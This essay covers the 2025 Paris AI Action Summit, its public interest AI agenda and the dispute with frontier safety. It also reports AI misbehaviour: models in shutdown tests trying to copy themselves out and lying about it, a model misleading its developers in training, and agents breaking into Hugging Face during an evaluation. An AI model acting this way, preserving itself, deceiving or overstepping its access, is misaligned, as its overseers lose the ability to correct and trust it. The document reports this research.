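# Public interest AI: the agenda of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit and its dispute with frontier safety

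## The frontier-safety agenda of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

Public interest AI means data, models and tools that people build and govern to meet public needs. They are usually open for reuse and funded at least partly outside the market. France and its partners made public interest AI a leading theme of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Founding members launched a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" there, according to the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Safety advocates saw a rival to their own work because the two earlier summits, at Bletchley and Seoul, had focused on severe risks from the most capable AI models, and France had "deprioritized" those risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) put it seven months before Paris.

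The frontier-safety agenda took shape in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT introduced large language models to the general public. That May, researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risk includes both human extinction and permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

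Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave the political version of the argument in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first summit. He said that people need not lose sleep over losing control of AI, and that some experts thought it would never happen. But "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", he said, as reported by Computer Weekly, the consequences would be incredibly serious. On this argument, even a small chance of losing control justifies preparing for it, because the harm would be so large and so hard to undo.

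Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* traces the technical worry to a July 2023 post by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI. Developers shape chatbots' behavior largely by training them on human ratings of their answers. Leike and Sutskever expected this method to fail once models surpassed the people rating them, and they wrote that nobody yet had a way to steer a system much more capable than humans. They hoped to have one by 2027.

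### What governments agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration. The countries included China, the United States, France, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones, so the threshold moves with the technology. It also includes narrow systems with comparably harmful abilities. The declaration says these systems could do great damage through deliberate misuse, with cybersecurity and biotechnology the areas of most concern, or through "unintended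 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning loss of control. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

The Bletchley Declaration also addresses harms that AI was already doing. It lists fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights, and calls them all "critically important". But its work programme has only two items, a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies to deal with them, and it has no comparable programme for bias or privacy. The declaration is also not binding. The signatories "resolve" to cooperate, but each may take its own approach to regulation.

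On the second day, a smaller group took more concrete steps. Ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading developers to work together on testing next-generation models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. France and its best-known AI start-up, Mistral AI, took part. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants.

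To do the testing, governments needed people who could examine a model as expertly as its makers could. Britain launched an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and renamed it in 2025. The United States announced its own institute the same week as Britain, Bloomberg reported in *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023), and placed it inside the Commerce Department.

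Testing before release matters because some mistakes are hard to reverse, especially with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company cannot recall such a model, although it can restrict one that runs on its own servers. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but the British institute had no legal power to demand early access and relied on the companies' goodwill. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

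The third product of Bletchley was a scientific report on what researchers knew about the abilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead an international group of academics in writing it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and the full one was due in time for the Paris summit.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some attendees proposed making the voluntary promises legally binding and presuming a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe. Participants also argued over open-source models, which might spread dangerous abilities but might also help innovation and outside scrutiny. They left these questions for the summits in South Korea and France. The argument over openness mattered a good deal in Paris, since public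 interest AI usually means AI that others can reuse.

### Seoul and the company commitments

The second summit was held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the eve of the summit, twenty-five AI scientists argued in the journal *Science* that governments had done too little since Bletchley, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). The Seoul agenda was already somewhat wider than Bletchley's, covering innovation and inclusivity as well as safety.

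Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said in a statement that before the French summit they would try to develop shared thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk unless someone reduced it. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* gives helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight as two of the examples of such abilities. China did not sign the statement.

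The main result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies voluntarily promised to assess and manage severe risks. Nine of the companies were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

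Each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the summit in France. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the commitments broadly require each company to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, explain how it chose them and give specific examples. The company then tests its models against those thresholds, before release and where appropriate during training, and explains which safeguards will keep the risk below them. The safeguards might change how the model behaves or protect its parameters from theft. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

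That last promise is strong as written. If a company set its threshold at giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, for instance, it would have to hold back a model that crossed it until safeguards reduced the risk. But the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. Under the commitments, companies are to seek input from governments and outside evaluators only "as appropriate", and they face no penalty for missing the deadline.

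The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the pledge by the deadline of 10 February 2025. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the same tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

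Compliance improved only a little afterwards. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists ten of the original sixteen signatories as having published a framework by late 2025. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and Mistral had published nothing that qualified as a framework. The absence of Mistral, a French company, was awkward for France, which had hosted the summit set as the deadline.

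A company could also publish a framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that their commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor already did. Still, lawmakers had begun to build on the frameworks, which gives the Seoul pledge more influence than its compliance record suggests.

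### The objections of 2023

Critics of this agenda had published their case before the first summit opened. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to address today's problems. Wachter later attended the Bletchley summit and called its focus on existential risk "really problematic".

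On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated it with two digital-rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla were among those who signed. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were concerned about concrete harms, such as algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. They also complained that a handful of large technology companies were gaining even more power, a concern that the public interest AI movement later took up.

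Two days later Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, spoke at the US embassy in London in front of the slogan "AI: in service of the public interest" (The National, *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI in the public interest*, 2023). She gave the example of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" (Harris, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Reporters took the speech as a challenge to Sunak's framing, which it partly was, but Harris also called AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons profound threats that demanded global action, and announced the American safety institute. She proposed defining AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

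Some of the critics attended the summit. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), a dozen civil-society attendees demanded evaluators independent of the industry and enforceable law instead of voluntary measures. One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the two camps overlapped more than the press coverage implied. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, told the leaders and executives there that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy.

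Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that concern about existential risk had drowned out other concerns. She had also come to doubt the language of risk itself. In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* she said that companies' eagerness to sign up to a risk-based approach had "set off red flags". She wanted lawmakers to start from people's rights and how to protect them, rather than from a list of what a technology might do badly.

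The Seoul record shows that these critics were right to distrust voluntary promises. Many safety advocates had reached the same view by different reasoning, and Bengio said that the measures taken at the two summits were not close to sufficient. The claim that a focus on existential risk draws attention and money away from present harms is harder to establish, and the letter's signatories gave no figures for either.

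The safety side answered that the two kinds of work can go on together. The UK government's summary of Bletchley records participants' view that addressing frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with addressing existing harms, and some funding supported this view. Britain and its partners announced £80 million at the summit for AI development work in Africa, and Harris announced an initial $200 million from ten philanthropies for causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Shortly before Paris, Bengio said he embraced "completely" the French organisers' aim of spreading AI's benefits worldwide. He asked only that governments also take precautions against loss of control, without waiting for scientists to agree on how likely it was.

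The reply seems correct about what governments can do, but it applies less well to a summit, which has two days, a limited guest list and one closing statement. Scientific American reported that about one in ten participants at Bletchley, many of them from civil society, were dissatisfied with the conversation. The work programme that came out of the summit was almost wholly about frontier AI. How the next host should divide its two days depended largely on how seriously it took the worst cases, and France's AI Commission took them much less seriously than Bengio did.

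## The French and civil-society case for public interest AI, 2024

The French government's expert commission on AI reported in March 2024, between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The economist Philippe Aghion chaired it with Anne Bouverot, who later organised the Paris summit. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) is mainly a plan for the French economy. Its 25 recommendations, which would cost about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, are meant to stop France and Europe from falling further behind the United States and China. But the chapter on international governance also has three proposals for the coming summit.

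The most ambitious proposal was a World AI Organization, which countries would found by treaty. Governments would hold half the seats, and the rest would go to people from research, companies, local territories and private bodies that work in the general interest. It would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also assess what scientists know about AI, as the United Nations' climate panel does for global warming.

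The Commission also wanted an International Fund for Public Interest AI, with around €500 million a year to pay for free and open AI services, independent research, and innovations in fields such as health and the environment. It kept the fund separate so that the body writing the rules would not also hand out the money. Under the third proposal, "1% AI", everyone investing heavily in computing power would commit 1% of it to developing countries. Of these ideas, the fund is the closest to what France launched eleven months later. Most of its money would have had to come from other donors, because the Commission budgeted only €300 million over five years for France's whole diplomatic effort.

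The Commission was less worried about extreme risks than the hosts of the Bletchley summit had been. In a chapter on "dedemonizing" AI, it said that people should be vigilant about the technology but not afraid of it. It called an existential threat from AI "still hypothetical", said the threat might never materialise, and refused to make it the centre of policy. It cited a RAND Corporation study as evidence that AI models were no more help with biological weapons than an online search. But the Commission did want France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems, to spot new risks early.

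Much of this reassurance was about the AI of early 2024. Sunak had been talking about later systems and had already granted that the worst outcomes were unlikely, so calling the risk hypothetical does not answer him. The Commission had a better answer in another chapter, where it predicted that machines would overtake people gradually, in one field after another. If that is right, governments will probably notice dangers early enough to respond. Bengio wanted precautions sooner because he did not think anyone could count on having that time.

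Critics in France replied with a counter-report, in which they called the Commission's treatment of risk unscientific. Among other complaints, they pointed out that the Commission described the one-sentence statement on extinction from May 2023, but its footnote cited the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The error suggests that the Commission had not read its opponents very closely, though it does not show that the Commission was wrong about the risk.

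### What counts as public interest AI

The phrase "public interest AI" had a stricter meaning in universities than in French diplomacy. Public Interest AI, a German research project, applies it to systems that support the outcomes best for "the long-term survival and well-being" of a group that forms a public. This definition doesn't specify who decides what is best for the group, so academics add conditions on how people build and run the system. It needs a public justification other than profit, and technical safeguards for accuracy, privacy and security. It should serve equality and give the people it affects a say in its design, and outsiders must be able to check it.

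The Dutch system SyRI shows why a good purpose is not enough. From 2014 the government used it to combine personal data and look for welfare and tax fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Nobody disputed that catching fraud was in the public interest, but the ministry kept the system's workings secret and gave the people affected no part in its design. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI because it violated the right to private life. UNICEF's Project Connect does much better on the same conditions. It uses satellite images to find schools and map which have internet access, and it publishes its data and methods.

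SyRI also shows that state-owned AI is not necessarily public interest AI, since a government can own a system that fails nearly every condition. "AI for good" describes only a project's aim. A company can run a project on crop disease and keep the data, the model and all the decisions to itself. Open-source AI is defined by what its licence lets other people do, and an advertiser can use it as freely as a hospital can.

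The French version of the idea was looser. France, whose envoy for the theme was Martin Tisné, wanted the summit to create a global platform that would support shared data, open models and citizen participation for any country or organisation to reuse. The plan gave little detail on who would decide what the public needs. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* also promised to showcase 50 projects on the United Nations' development goals under the same heading, which made public interest AI hard to distinguish from "AI for good". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page called the theme "Public Service AI". Two professors at the European New School of Digital Studies told Züger (2024), in *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker*, that public interest AI risked becoming a marketing label because companies' need for profit conflicts with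 the public interest.

Meta's Llama 2 is a hard case for any definition of public interest AI. Anyone could download the model for free, adapt it and use it commercially, unless their service had more than 700 million users. But Meta paid for it and chose its purpose, the public had no say in how it was made, and outsiders could check it only in part because Meta did not release the training data. On the strict definition, Llama 2 is not public interest AI. A private model can still be used to build public interest AI, though. For example, a health service could adapt Llama 2 to a language that companies neglect, consult patients, and publish its test results, and that tool might well qualify.

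### The argument for public money

The backers' case starts from the claim that a few companies in the United States and China control most of the advanced AI industry. The French Commission had good evidence for part of this claim. A single company dominated the design of chips for training large models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on public cloud services in 2021, and the leading American start-ups relied on the same three companies for funding. The Commission also saw cultural harm. English texts made up 93% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and ChatGPT credited the Wright brothers with the first aeroplane flight even when asked in France, where people might name Clément Ader.

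The evidence is weaker for AI models than for chips and cloud services. The Commission itself said the AI economy was still in its infancy, and noted that two French companies had models in a worldwide ranking of the twelve most accurate. Competition law might also do more about concentration than a fund could. The Commission recommended stronger competition rules as well, because it expected the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, to address only some of the problems.

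The backers also claim that safety rules can make concentration worse. Testing and reporting cost a large company a smaller share of its income than they cost a start-up, so even a well-meant rule can protect the leading companies. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, found this suspicion throughout the Commission's work. His example was an American order that made cloud providers report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines. By his account, the Commission saw the order as an attempt to slow down foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American dominance.

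Pouget also pointed out that the US government had imposed reporting requirements on American AI companies. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models do not affect most newcomers, since few can afford to train one.

The more awkward objection is that France had its own company to protect. Mistral AI was building models to compete with the world's best, and open models were a prominent part of its strategy. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the Commission, as did Yann LeCun of Meta, which also released open models. Pouget wrote that France had nearly sunk the European Union's AI Act when it tried to weaken the new restrictions on powerful systems. He thought other countries would follow France only if it could convince them that it was not simply protecting its would-be champions.

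This is a good reason to examine the French argument closely, but not to dismiss it. A rule can reduce a real danger and shelter large companies at the same time. American companies that favour strict rules have interests too. Pouget thought France lacked its own plan for dealing with risks. He advised it to offer one rather than deny the existing framing, and warned that going back on earlier agreements would antagonise its allies.

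Tisné also argued that many valuable AI applications are held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power. Bouverot's example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It learned from a public database in which scientists around the world had been depositing protein structures for decades. No company would have paid for that work in the hope of training an AI system on it one day. On this view, a public fund could pay for similar collections on subjects such as cancer or neglected languages, and others would find uses for them.

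AlphaFold shows what shared data can do, but it also needed the researchers and computers of one of the world's richest companies. The Commission's budget does not suggest that data was the main bottleneck either. The Commission proposed €7.7 billion over five years for a European chip industry and another €1 billion for computing power, but €35 million for a system for sharing cultural data with AI developers. Health was the exception, with €3 billion for a programme that included making medical data easier to share. Tisné's claim therefore probably holds in some fields, including medicine, but is less convincing as a general rule.

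The backers therefore concluded that public and charitable money should pay for shared data, small models, open tools and audits. The Commission made the most careful version of this case. It wanted public support to go to components that need little capital or that private companies have no interest in building, such as adaptations of models to rare languages. This would avoid a race against American companies that a public fund would surely lose. Start-ups in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, raised $22 billion in 2023, roughly forty times the yearly budget the Commission proposed for its fund. A fund of that size could fill gaps in the market, but it could not do much about the concentration that had prompted the argument.

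Some of the strongest criticism came from people who shared the worry about corporate power. Birhane, who had spoken on a panel about public interest AI in Paris, wrote an essay after the summit called *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*. She objected that many public interest AI projects simply give the public more AI. Better health data, she argued, could bring large benefits to technology companies and little to patients. AlphaFold shows how that can happen, since a Google company turned public protein data into a famous product, although it then shared the results widely. Birhane wanted funders to support independent audits, investigative journalism, trade unions and legal action instead. Her objection does not rule out shared data, but it means a funder should settle who may use the data, and on what terms, before paying for it.

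### Open models and independent audits

The public interest and frontier-safety agendas conflict most directly over open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after its release. The Commission argued that such models posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. It judged them against what people could already get, reasoning that a model that explains virology adds little if a search engine helps just as much. It conceded that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and made it easier to create sexual or other images of people without their consent, but argued that restricting new models would not help because existing ones could already do both. It added that users could get around some safeguards on closed models too.

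This argument was reasonable for the models of early 2024, but it does not apply to a model with a dangerous ability that no public model has yet. Once a company releases such a model, people can already get that ability, which makes the next release look harmless. A company's power to restrict a closed model after release also matters more as models become more capable.

The Commission was right to stress that openness has safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open model themselves instead of relying on the company's account, and many people can work on fixing its faults. The Commission also described openness as a "gradient". A developer can release the code, the trained parameters, the training data or a description of the methods without releasing all of them. France's plan for the platform likewise allowed controlled access where open access was unsuitable.

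The conflict was narrower than the rhetoric on either side implied. Most of what the backers wanted to fund, such as datasets, language tools and small models, was far from the frontier and raised few of the worries discussed at Bletchley. The dispute was really about a handful of very capable models, which a fund of this kind could not afford to build and in which France's stake was mainly commercial.

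The two sides had much in common on audits. The Commission wanted auditors independent of the companies selling AI, and international standards for their work. Birhane called for independent audits with public results. The Paris partnership launched as Current AI, and its founding announcement (Current AI, 2025) listed transparency and auditing among its aims. Safety advocates had wanted outside testing since before Bletchley, and the weak company frameworks that followed Seoul strengthened their case.

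But they would not all have audited for the same things. A test for whether a hiring system discriminates against women does not show whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and the two need different experts. The Commission also advised against a single French "AI Safety Office" and preferred to spread the work among the authorities that already supervised each industry. That makes sense for medical devices or banking, but it is less clear which authority would have checked a general-purpose model for signs that it could escape human control.

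### What the consultations found

Before the summit, France consulted more than 800 people from governments, companies, research and civil society through contact groups that began in the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry. The group on public interest AI had more than 200 members and had met three times when the organisers published their press kit. Academics also sent written advice. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Priorities for the 2025 French AI Action Summit*, for example, focused on work, the environment and trust.

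An online public consultation ran from 16 September to 4 November 2024. According to its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people took part, submitting 575 proposals and casting 121,325 votes. The organisers grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones but did not rank them. The popular idea with the most proposals (34) was to monitor the expansion of AI and keep it under human control, including to prevent a "potential loss of control". The idea with the next most (27) was to limit AI to particular uses.

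Participants liked some of what the public interest camp proposed, including AI for medical diagnosis and independent access for researchers who study bias. The broader idea of using AI to solve problems such as food shortages and homelessness was controversial, as were proposals to make AI free for everyone or to ban it altogether. Although the question was about the public good, many participants wrote about control. They had chosen to take part and were not a representative sample, and the count of proposals measures how often an idea came up, not how strongly people felt about it.

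The French Commission had seen the same unease in a 2023 survey, in which 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports an OpinionWay poll, conducted for a French AI-safety group, in which only 8% of French people wanted faster AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily. The group had an interest in showing public support for slowing AI, but the Commission, which played down extreme risks, did not.

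The experts gave similar advice. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* summarises a consultation of more than 200 people from universities, nonprofits, trade unions and scientific bodies on five continents. It lists five priorities, again without scoring them. The first is global governance, including a call for international scientific cooperation on AI risks, followed by shared safety standards. The experts wanted clear thresholds for oversight and a public report card on whether companies had kept their promises, which would have covered the commitments made at Seoul. The last priority is public interest uses of AI, where the experts favoured a few fields with proven benefits, such as healthcare and climate action, over spreading AI everywhere.

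## The Paris summit and the response of safety advocates, 2025–2026

France and India co-chaired the summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which was much larger than the two before it. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The organisers divided the programme's parallel sessions into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was now part of "trust in AI". The agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control.

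The trust track was supposed to rest on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues", according to the law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*. The closest thing to such a consensus was the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had led since the Bletchley summit and which came out shortly before the Paris one. The News reported that 96 experts had compiled it, with the backing of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It covered familiar problems such as fake content, as well as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

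The organisers left the report to a side event. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it was discussed in a back room, while companies' safety frameworks were discussed at hastily organised meetings in hotels around the city. Banners in the main hall promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. France did hold a scientific conference on AI and society, but the Foreign Ministry scheduled it for 6 and 7 February, before the political leaders met.

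Much of the talk in the main hall was about investment. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France over the next few years, and used the phrase "plug, baby, plug" to tell investors that French electricity was ready for them. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, spoke on the second day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He also said that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company, an argument the French Commission would have recognised.

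### The final statement

The summit's statement has six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, safe and trustworthy; helping innovation while avoiding market concentration; improving AI's effects on work; making it sustainable; and coordinating international governance. To pursue these priorities, the signatories pointed to the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

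The platform is the most concrete of the three. Its founders promised to support digital public goods, meaning software, data or models that serve a public purpose and that anyone may use, study and adapt. They also promised help with computing power, talent, financing and audits. The statement gives no budget for the platform and no rules for running it.

The signatories devote one three-sentence paragraph to trust and safety. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They make no new commitment on frontier AI and leave out Bletchley's warnings of catastrophic harm and problems of control.

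The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Neither did Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey or the Philippines, which had all signed at Bletchley.

The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security, and safety advocates could agree with that. But the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, thought Britain was also aligning itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the European Union's. The two motives are compatible. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, told the AI newsletter Transformer that if the United States refused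 to sign, Britain should strongly consider refusing too.

The American government did not explain its decision. CSIS reported that the government disliked the statement's references to diversity, inclusivity, the environment and multilateral bodies. According to RUSI, The Times reported during the summit that the Americans had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Of these, the statement left out only existential risk. It is unclear whether American pressure contributed to this omission, since a draft from 30 January already left the subject out and the French organisers had their own reasons for avoiding it.

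### The objections

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, saw the draft before the summit. He called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The final text was identical to the draft. Russell suspected that France was playing down safety to reassure companies that it would not impose obligations on them. He also thought the timing was bad because AI models had begun to deceive people in tests, as researchers had predicted for a decade.

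Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to regulate AI like other dangerous industries. He told the news agency AFP that anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor outside Paris must first show government-appointed experts that it is safe. Voluntary promises could have been a step towards such a system, but in his view Paris had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley. His institute urged countries not to sign the statement.

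The reactor comparison is weakened by the lack of an agreed way to show that a frontier model will stay under control, whereas engineers know a good deal about how to show that a reactor is safe. Requiring such proof for a licence might amount to banning the most capable models. Tegmark, who thought companies were closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it, would see that as a reason to wait, while someone who doubts the danger would see it as a reason to reject the comparison.

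Bengio shared France's wider aims and made a more moderate objection. He based his case for precautions on more than loss of control, telling AFP that proof was "steadily appearing" of risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. In the longer term, he feared that AI systems might develop a will to survive and therefore resist human control. CSIS described him as "omnipresent" at the side events.

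In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He predicted that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He argued that governments therefore had little time to deal with three problems: keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, managing the security risks, and handling what could be the largest change ever to the global labour market. Amodei asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure the risks, including through outside evaluators. He had a commercial interest in the first problem, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but enforced transparency would have restricted his own company as well.

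The newsletter Transformer complained of broken promises. Its piece *Leaked* pointed out that the Paris text contained neither the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had said they would work on nor a plan for developing them. This objection is the hardest to answer because it does not depend on how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. France could have argued that thresholds were a mistake, but it let the subject drop.

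In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that companies cannot decide on their own how much risk the public should accept, and that governments find it hard to act alone. At a summit, governments can jointly tell companies what they expect, but nobody in Paris asked the companies to improve their safety frameworks. Wildeford was glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign the summit's declaration.

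### The replies, and the evidence since

Bouverot had answered some of this in an interview before the summit. She said that Bletchley had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT. Asked about AI escaping human control, she said, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and told AFP that France did not want to spend its time "talking only about the risks".

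Her remarks were only about loss of control and the present, though Transformer took them as a dismissal of catastrophic risks in general. Even so, "no evidence" was too strong. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research had given leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced being shut down. Some tried, unsuccessfully, to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it when questioned. That month Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research also showed that a version of Anthropic's model Claude could strategically mislead its developers during training. These were artificial tests, and the models did no harm. Bouverot could fairly have called the evidence weak or preliminary. But her own standard of starting from the scientific consensus was a reason to put Bengio's report in the main hall.

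The evidence became stronger over the next eighteen months. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, still found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant areas. It also found that models could more often tell a test from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a supporter of Current AI, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident was far from a permanent loss of human control and does not show that one is likely, but it does mean that AI acting outside its developers' control can no longer be called science fiction.

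Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made a more careful case for France's change of direction. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argued that existential risk had always been a distraction from serious dangers that testers could already examine, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, and help for amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. He wrote that politicians had adopted the vague term "AI safety" partly to talk about these dangers and partly to placate people who feared extinction, and that they would have more room to address the dangers if they stopped trying to placate those people.

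MacCarthy's list has a lot in common with the Bletchley agenda, so he was objecting to only one part of that agenda, loss of control. The Paris statement mentions just one of the dangers on his list, disinformation, as "information integrity". It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, though he thought it had gained room to address such dangers. MacCarthy still wanted Britain and the United States to sign it, to settle the argument about existential risk.

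Events in Britain fit his argument better. Days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Yet Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for the institute, also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Some critics feared the institute would now pay less attention to algorithmic bias. MacCarthy shared this concern because he considered bias a real risk that any testing body should assess.

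### What displaced safety in Paris

Safety advocates made two complaints about the Paris summit that are easy to confuse. One was that public interest AI had replaced safety, and the other was that commercial promotion had pushed both aside.

The first complaint is partly true, since public interest AI had its own track while safety shared one, and the platform was the main achievement listed in the statement. But several of the summit's strongest critics liked the platform. Wildeford described Current AI as "clearly a good thing". Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, who wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks, called the platform "promising". An early plan for the platform even included tools for trust and safety, according to a leaked presentation that Politico obtained.

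The second complaint has stronger evidence. People who worked on present harms were disappointed too. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) quotes David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, who said the statement did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on extreme risks, noticed that discussion of current harms was muted as well. Even the Oxford scholars, who welcomed the move away from existential threats, thought the democracies had missed a chance to agree on regulation.

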